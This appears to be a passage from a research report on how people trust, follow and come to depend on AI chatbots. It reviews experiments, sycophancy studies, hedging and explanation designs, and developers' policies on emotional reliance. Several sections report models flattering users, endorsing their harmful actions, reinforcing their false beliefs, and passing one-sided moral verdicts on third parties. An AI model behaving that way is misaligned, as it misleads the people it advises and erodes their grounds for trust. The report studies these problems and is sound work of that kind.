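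In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one.

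Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would follow about 93% with one standard deviation more trust, and about 54% with one standard deviation less. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, though, so some may have reported high trust because they had just followed the chatbot seven times. None of the participants had learned which answers were wrong.

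Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In their three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all the cases in which participants followed the chatbot as surrender, but they observed only the participants' answers, not their reasoning, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

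The choice of puzzles also makes the 73% hard to interpret. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of on their own, and more than half of the answers given without a chatbot were wrong, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage. Given the wrong advice, people failed about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

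Overall, people scored higher with the chatbot, averaging about 51% when it was right half the time, compared with 46% alone. By the same arithmetic, access would raise the average score if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Results from seven puzzles built around a tempting mistake can't establish such a general claim, but they do show that people's scores can rise and fall with the quality of the advice.

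People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence didn't clearly fall with the number of wrong answers they had received. This suggests poor calibration, which matters because people decide whether to check an answer partly by how sure they feel.

In the third experiment, participants checked the AI's answers more when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer they gave and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the comparison group, but still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of the right answers than the comparison group did. Because they got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

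How often people follow wrong AI advice varies across tasks. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) correctly overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time without explanations and 38% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They resisted wrong advice about twice as often as participants in Shaw and Nave's study who solved puzzles without rewards.

### Trust and checking

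In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire about trusting and believing an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the two shared about 18% of their variance. This is direct evidence that people who report more trust also act on more advice, which the surveys of dependence couldn't provide. The correlation includes both correct and incorrect advice, so it measures reliance, not over-reliance.

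People who made more use of the AI's explanations also reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. An explanation comes from the same system as the answer and may contain the same mistake, even though reading it can feel like checking. If Ruth asks the chatbot why clause 9 protects her, she will probably get a fluent reason, even if reading the clause would show her that it doesn't.

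*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. The respondents described more than 900 tasks. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. Because the survey collected people's own accounts of their thinking, and only once, it can't show that confidence in AI made anyone think less.

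Thinking less isn't always a mistake. A manager who no longer proofreads an AI's meeting summaries may have learned that the errors are few and harmless. She would be over-trusting the AI only if she believed the summaries were better than they are. To find out, researchers would need to grade the AI's work as well as ask people about their own, and the survey didn't include that grading.

### Sycophancy and warmth

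Users often judge a chatbot's answers by whether they match their own beliefs. This works only if the chatbot reaches its answers independently of the user's views. A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, so its answers can match the user's beliefs and still be wrong.

Ruth is right on 60 of the 100 contract questions. The older model agrees with her on 60 questions, and she is right on 50 of those, so when it agrees she can be 83% sure of her answer instead of 60%. Suppose instead that she writes, "I'm fairly sure they can't reuse my sketches, is that right?", and the model always confirms what she says. It then agrees with her on all 100 questions, including the 40 she gets wrong, so its agreement no longer helps her judge whether she is right. If she still takes it as an independent opinion, she will feel surer every time.

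Schemmer and colleagues' two fractions would not detect this problem, because they count only disagreements and a perfectly sycophantic model never disagrees. Researchers therefore have to test the model itself. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses questions with known answers and a wrong answer to each. The test might press the model to agree that Lyon is the capital of France, or that water boils at 110 °C at normal pressure. For questions with no established answer, such as the exact composition of a distant planet's core, the test offers a precise invented one.

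Sycophancy can also increase trust directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though its advice was no better.

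This is a problem for companies that train models on people's ratings. If users give higher ratings to replies that take their side, training will tend to produce more of those replies, even if nobody at the company wants a model that flatters users.

A model can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a doctor can deliver bad news kindly, but training a model to be warm may also change what it says. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared five models with versions trained to respond more warmly. The warm versions' error rates were about 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to support users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. An upset person may therefore get a less reliable answer when they are least inclined to check it.

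It is less certain that warmth also increases trust. It did modestly in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, but not clearly in Yazan and colleagues'. If warmth both raises trust and lowers accuracy in real products, it would widen the gap between how much users trust a model and how accurate it is. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in warm models they made themselves, and a company that trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid much of it.

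### Users who treat the model as an authority

Some people's deference to AI goes beyond following a particular answer. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. One warning sign was "authority projection", in which users treat the model as having the final say over their lives.

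Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. In some cases, the model passed firm moral judgement on a user's partner based only on the user's account. In others, it wrote an entire message about a private matter, which the user appeared to send word for word.

Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer the flattering model, and it means that user satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. But Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm. They usually couldn't see what people did after the conversation, or whether someone who asked the model to decide for them would otherwise have relied on something else, such as a horoscope.

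### When errors become rare

As models improve, users have less room to over-trust their general accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time, users can overestimate its accuracy by at most two percentage points. But they also have a harder time finding out how reliable it is. A user who checks ten random answers has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error if 20% of the model's answers are wrong, but only about an 18% chance if 2% are wrong. To be 95% sure of finding an error, the user would have to check 14 answers in the first case and about 150 in the second.

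Most people will stop long before 150, and they may be right to. Suppose a lawyer who would catch any error charges Ruth $50 to check an answer, and an uncaught error would cost her $1,000. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves her $200 on average, well above the fee. If it is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves her only $20, which is less than the fee. But if an error could cost her $20,000, the check would be worth it even at 2%. A user with calibrated trust therefore checks less as models improve, but keeps checking the few answers where an error could be very expensive.

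High average accuracy also hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries at all the variants in a group. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 points lower under this stricter requirement than when it had several chances.

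Each of the five best models solved every group at least once in four tries, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Ruth might test a chatbot before trusting it by giving it a clause she already understands. If it gets the clause right, she may conclude that it can read clauses of that type, but it may misread a nearly identical one the next day.

These results overstate how often people encounter errors in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to someone who only types questions. But even at a 3% error rate, a person who asks 20 questions a week would get at least one wrong answer in nearly half of all weeks.

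Many of the errors that good models still make are subtle. An invented court case, for example, seems real to anyone who doesn't look it up. But anyone could spot the mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' test by looking at the picture. A user who has seen the same model solve difficult mathematics may not think to check.

### Advice without an answer key

Calibration needs a record of right and wrong answers, and no such record exists for whether Ruth should leave her partner after their quarrels about money. She can't live through both choices and compare them. Even if she leaves and is happy, she might have been happier staying, and the advice might still have been poor. Two sensible friends who knew all the facts could also disagree because one cares more about security and the other about freedom.

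*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system. It studies how people choose between an AI adviser that agrees with their decision and one that agrees with the values behind it. Agreement on values may be a reasonable ground for trust on such questions, as it is when people choose which friend to ask, but a sycophantic model can easily fake it.

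The same difficulty affects the idea of over-reliance. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the threshold is fairly clear for tasks, where an output can be plainly wrong, but that there is no equivalent for how many comforting conversations are too many. They look instead for reliance that has become compulsive, crowded out other people or reduced someone's ability to decide for themselves. This is a workable test for dependence, but it doesn't show whether a particular piece of advice deserved to be followed.

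Experiments can avoid part of the problem by comparing groups. For a 2025 study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues recruited about 2,300 people in the UK. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and others talked to it about their hobbies and interests. About three-quarters of those who got advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice group was doing no better than the hobbies group.

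If they expected the advice to make them happier within weeks, then as a group they expected too much. But well-being is only one measure of good advice. A woman who takes a chatbot's suggestion to report a dishonest employer may be miserable for a year and never regret it. A group average also doesn't show whether the advice she received was good. People may also be most willing to follow suggestions they were already leaning towards.

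Users can check some of the facts behind personal advice. For example, a model's advice to move out may rest on a claim about how much notice a landlord must give. A user's trust in the facts in a model's advice can be well calibrated even if they have no idea how to rate its judgement.

Researchers can also catch some bad advice without knowing the right answer. Suppose two sisters quarrel over who should look after their father, and each asks the same model whether she is mainly at fault. If it tells each sister that the other is mainly at fault, it has misled at least one of them. If this happened in 40% of quarrels, at least 20% of the model's verdicts would be wrong, no matter who was at fault. The true share could be much higher, because even when the model blames the same sister in both conversations, it may be blaming the wrong one.

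## Ways to match trust to accuracy and limit harmful dependence

Even if trust leads to dependence, lowering trust may not be the right response. A company or regulator could instead try to match trust to a model's accuracy, or leave trust alone and change something else.

People mostly overestimate how accurate models are, which is a reason to lower trust, and a general warning is inexpensive and reaches everybody. But it would probably do little about dependence. Even if the link Fang and colleagues found between trust and emotional dependence were entirely causal, a warning that lowered trust by a full point on their 7-point scale would lower emotional dependence by only about an eighth of a point on a 5-point scale. Based on the British survey, cutting trust by half a standard deviation would lower task dependence by at most about 1.2 points on a scale from 6 to 36. Users would also reject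 more correct answers, and people like Daniel, who keeps asking because he doubts the replies, might ask even more often.

Correcting trust means raising it where a model is reliable and lowering it where it isn't. This directly addresses the problem of people relying on wrong answers, but it could increase dependence. A bookkeeper who learns that a model gets 98% of her invoices right has good reason to give it more of them, and she may then get out of practice.

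The case for leaving trust alone is that much of the harm doesn't come from trust. The insurance clerk depends on a model she distrusts, and the man who writes emails with a model's help after a stroke may trust it exactly as much as he should. Both need a way to cope when the service fails. Companies can also reduce over-trust by making models more accurate or less sycophantic, even if people trust them as much as before. But none of these measures would help the man who asks twice a year whether two medicines are safe together and believes a wrong reply.

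### Telling people when a model is unsure

In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search assistant that was right on four of the eight. For one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". This group gave the same answer as the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. They also got more questions right (73% compared with 64%). People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, did about as well as the first-person hedge group (74%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects, which could be due to chance.

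The hedges hardly changed how people rated the AI's qualities (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without hedges), but people's willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91. In this report's terms, trust fell while perceived trustworthiness stayed about the same, so a questionnaire covering only the AI's qualities would have missed the effect.

Hedges also make people less likely to accept correct answers. When the AI was right, people in the first-person group answered correctly 92% of the time if it didn't hedge and 89% if it did, a drop of about 3 points. When it was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52%, a gain of about 8.4 points. At these rates, hedging improves overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of hedged answers are wrong (3 / (3 + 8.4)). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is 44%. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis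 of about 90 people per group.

A model that is wrong 2% of the time would therefore do harm by hedging every answer. Even selective hedging is hard. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 10 of them wrong, and hedges the 20 it is least sure of. If those 20 include half of the errors, 25% of the hedged answers are wrong, and the hedges do about as much good as harm.

The wording and length of an answer also affect how much people trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that people were less confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more uncertainty, whichever model had written it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length might therefore offset some of the effect of hedging.

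Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking at several levels of detail. People who saw uncertainty marked on single tokens, the fragments from which a model builds its text, agreed with the model more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on relations. Yet all the groups, including one that saw no marking, reported about the same confidence in the model's responses (3.4 to 3.6 out of 5), so here, too, people's behaviour differed but their stated opinion of the model did not.

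### Explanations and sources

The experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The last two columns estimate how many questions people would get right if the model were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

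| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Right overall, model 50% accurate | Right overall, model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But explanations increased agreement with right answers more than sources did, so people should do better with explanations alone than with sources alone once a model is right more than about three-quarters of the time. This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate model's answers in the same way. Adding sources to an explanation seems to help at any level of accuracy.

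When the model's answer was wrong, sources made people less likely to agree with it but also more confident in their final answer. Average confidence was 4.9 out of 7 with neither feature and 5.4 with sources. Some of this confidence may have been justified, since a person who had read a source and rejected the model's answer had reason to feel sure. But people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. The links in the experiment were real and relevant. Irrelevant or invented sources could make an answer seem just as credible without helping people reject it as often when it is wrong.

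People noticed contradictions more readily than errors. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with 85% of the answers whose explanations were consistent and 62% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves. People who had first watched the video presenting models as machines agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers, but agreed with consistent ones as often as other participants did. This is promising because the video made people more selective. However, half of the answers in the experiment contradicted themselves, which is far more than people would normally see. The video also wouldn't help people notice an error in an answer that doesn't contradict itself.

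### Disclaimers, hidden answers and thinking first

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to a model's advice on the same tasks. The 400 participants, all in the US, each answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the advice unchanged. For others, the researchers added a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information", highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

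The table covers only cases where the person and the model disagreed at first. For the jars, any move towards the model's estimate counts as following it.

| Advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
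| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Removing the answer made people much better at resisting bad estimates and much worse at using good ones. If it had the same effect on Ruth's 100 contract questions, she would lose more right answers than she saved. With the newer model, only the chatbot is right on 37 questions, and only Ruth is right on 2. She would lose about nine right answers by following good advice less often (37 × 0.24) and save fewer than one by resisting bad advice more often (2 × 0.28). Even with the older model, she would lose seven and save three.

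The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, where people became better at telling good advice from bad. But this was the only one of twelve such comparisons to reach statistical significance, and it did so only narrowly, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the measures clearly changed how many final answers people got right. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every time. People rated the advice as less helpful when any of the three measures was used, and removing the answer nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice about the jars.

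Everyone in this experiment had to think before seeing the advice, but those who got plain advice still followed more than half of the bad advice on the logic questions. Thinking first therefore doesn't guarantee that people will reject bad advice. The experiment can't show whether thinking first helped, because no group saw the advice immediately.

An earlier experiment made that kind of comparison with a simulated AI instead of a language model. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by swapping ingredients. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. As a group, they followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. But participants least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most,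 and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If a company made these steps optional, the people who needed them most might switch them off.

### Do accuracy warnings reach people who want comfort?

All of these experiments used questions with right answers, and none measured dependence. One objection to relying on accuracy warnings is that they won't affect people who use a chatbot for comfort, because their bond may not depend on believing its factual claims. The woman whose companion app invented film plots knew it was inaccurate and still grieved when it closed.

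Some evidence supports this objection. Kirk and colleagues' friendlier chatbots increased attachment without seeming more helpful. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot's competence affected trust much more than it affected closeness. If those effects are proportional, a warning that made a chatbot seem less competent and so lowered trust by half a point would reduce closeness by only about 0.09 points on a 7-point scale.

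Results from the Trust-In-LLMs Index suggest the opposite, because people who scored high on "closeness" usually scored high on "reliance" too. However, De Duro and colleagues deliberately wrote the index's statements about models as tools, not companions, so their survey could have missed people who love a chatbot they know is unreliable.

Comfort can depend on a belief that accuracy warnings don't address. Daniel feels better only while he believes that his girlfriend is busy. A notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" gives him no particular reason to doubt this, but a notice that it tends to reassure whoever is typing would give him one. The woman with the companion app might have benefited from a warning that the company could close it. She could then have kept enjoying the app while staying in touch with other people.

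Researchers could test this by randomly giving new users of a companion app either no warning or one of three warnings, about factual errors, flattery or the app shutting down. After three months, they could ask everyone to take a week's break and record how distressed people were. They would also need to record whether people turned to anyone else, because a warning about flattery could leave a lonely person doubting the chatbot's comfort and without anyone else to comfort them.

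### What developers do about emotional reliance

Companies can train models to respond differently to people who seem too attached, instead of warning users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs that someone has an exclusive attachment to the model that interferes with their relationships, well-being or obligations. Like Yan's definition of dependence, OpenAI's description of this attachment requires some sign of harm.

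OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that the 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

The true number could be much higher or lower. OpenAI acknowledges that a system for detecting rare conversations must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If 0.05% of users were too attached, and the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.145% of users. Fewer than a third of those would be real cases. The system would also miss some real cases because it can detect only what people write, and someone who is miserable without ChatGPT may never mention it there.

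OpenAI also updated its default model, GPT-5, that month, after consulting more than 170 clinicians. It gives three measures of the improvement on emotional reliance:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5 in August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% |
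| Clinicians' ratings on difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |

The automated test showed the largest improvement, with undesired replies falling by about 95%, but it is also the furthest from human judgement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the replies according to OpenAI's own policies, and that the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 still giving more than half as many undesired replies as GPT-4o. The automated test compared GPT-5 with a different model, which could explain some of the difference between the two results. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings of sensitive replies, so there is no clear standard for a model to meet.

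These tests measure replies, and a better reply does not necessarily make anyone less dependent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells ChatGPT that they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT replies that it wants to add to the good things people offer, not replace them, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A counsellor might ask the same thing, but the question also gives the user a reason to continue the chat. To find out whether such replies do more to encourage connection with others or to prolong the chat, OpenAI could randomly vary them and track whether people later spend more time with others.

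OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. For users it knows or believes to be under 18, the model should also refuse romantic role play and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the emotional reliance test for under-18s. OpenAI cautions that these tests focus on hard cases and don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, so the 98% from 2025 can't be used as a baseline for later results.

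Outside evaluations are rarer. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts like those people send to chatbots they feel close to, and used them to test four models from different companies. All four models' replies reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Companies have since replaced those models, and a warm reply isn't necessarily harmful, but the test shows that outsiders can check this behaviour without access to private conversations.

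Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then simply provide it. If the person has said that they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. Claude may also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and it isn't evidence of how Claude behaves or what happens to its users.

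### Discouraging a dependence that the user endorses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standards can conflict. Suppose a retired man talks to a chatbot every evening, has stopped going to his chess club and says he is happier. OpenAI might count this as a concerning sign because he has given up a human activity for the chatbot. But if he has thought it over and still prefers the chatbot, his reliance seems to meet Anthropic's standard.

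Whether a designer may discourage him depends partly on the method. Some companion apps make the chatbot seem to need a daily visit. Removing that feature doesn't override his choices, since he never asked for the pressure. Telling him that the company might change or close the chatbot also respects his choice, by making it better informed. Suggesting that he go back to the club is more intrusive, but he can ignore the suggestion. If the chatbot repeated it every evening, it might start to sound like a reproach, especially if he had left because the other members were unkind.

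Cutting off an adult user would need a strong reason. When Replika removed erotic role play, some adults lost a feature they had chosen and paid for, and the removal caused distress. Restrictions are easier to justify for children, for people who have tried to stop and can't, and for people whose use harms someone else, such as a neglected child. Otherwise, the designer would be overruling an adult's choice about how to spend their own time.

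One objection is that dependence can lead a person to approve of it. After two years with a chatbot, the man may prefer it only because he has lost the habit of talking to people. This is possible, but people's tastes also change when they marry or move to the country, and we don't conclude from this alone that their new preferences aren't their own. There would be better reason to doubt his preference if he hid how much he uses the chatbot, or if he defended his use at night and regretted it the next morning.

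A chatbot could also ask him in advance how he wants to use it. While calm, he might set a limit of an hour an evening or ask for a reminder about the club on Thursdays. The chatbot would then hold him to his own decision instead of the company's. This wouldn't help people who never set a limit, and they may include some of the most dependent.

Companies have a stake in these judgments. They have reason to accept a user's endorsement too readily, because they earn money from returning users, and to send distressed people away too quickly, because they fear lawsuits. Some protections don't require companies to judge anyone's motives. A company could keep a model running for several months after announcing its withdrawal and let people take their conversation history to a competitor. The man at his chatbot would have time to prepare for its loss, and the man who writes emails after a stroke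 would have time to find a replacement before he needed it for work.
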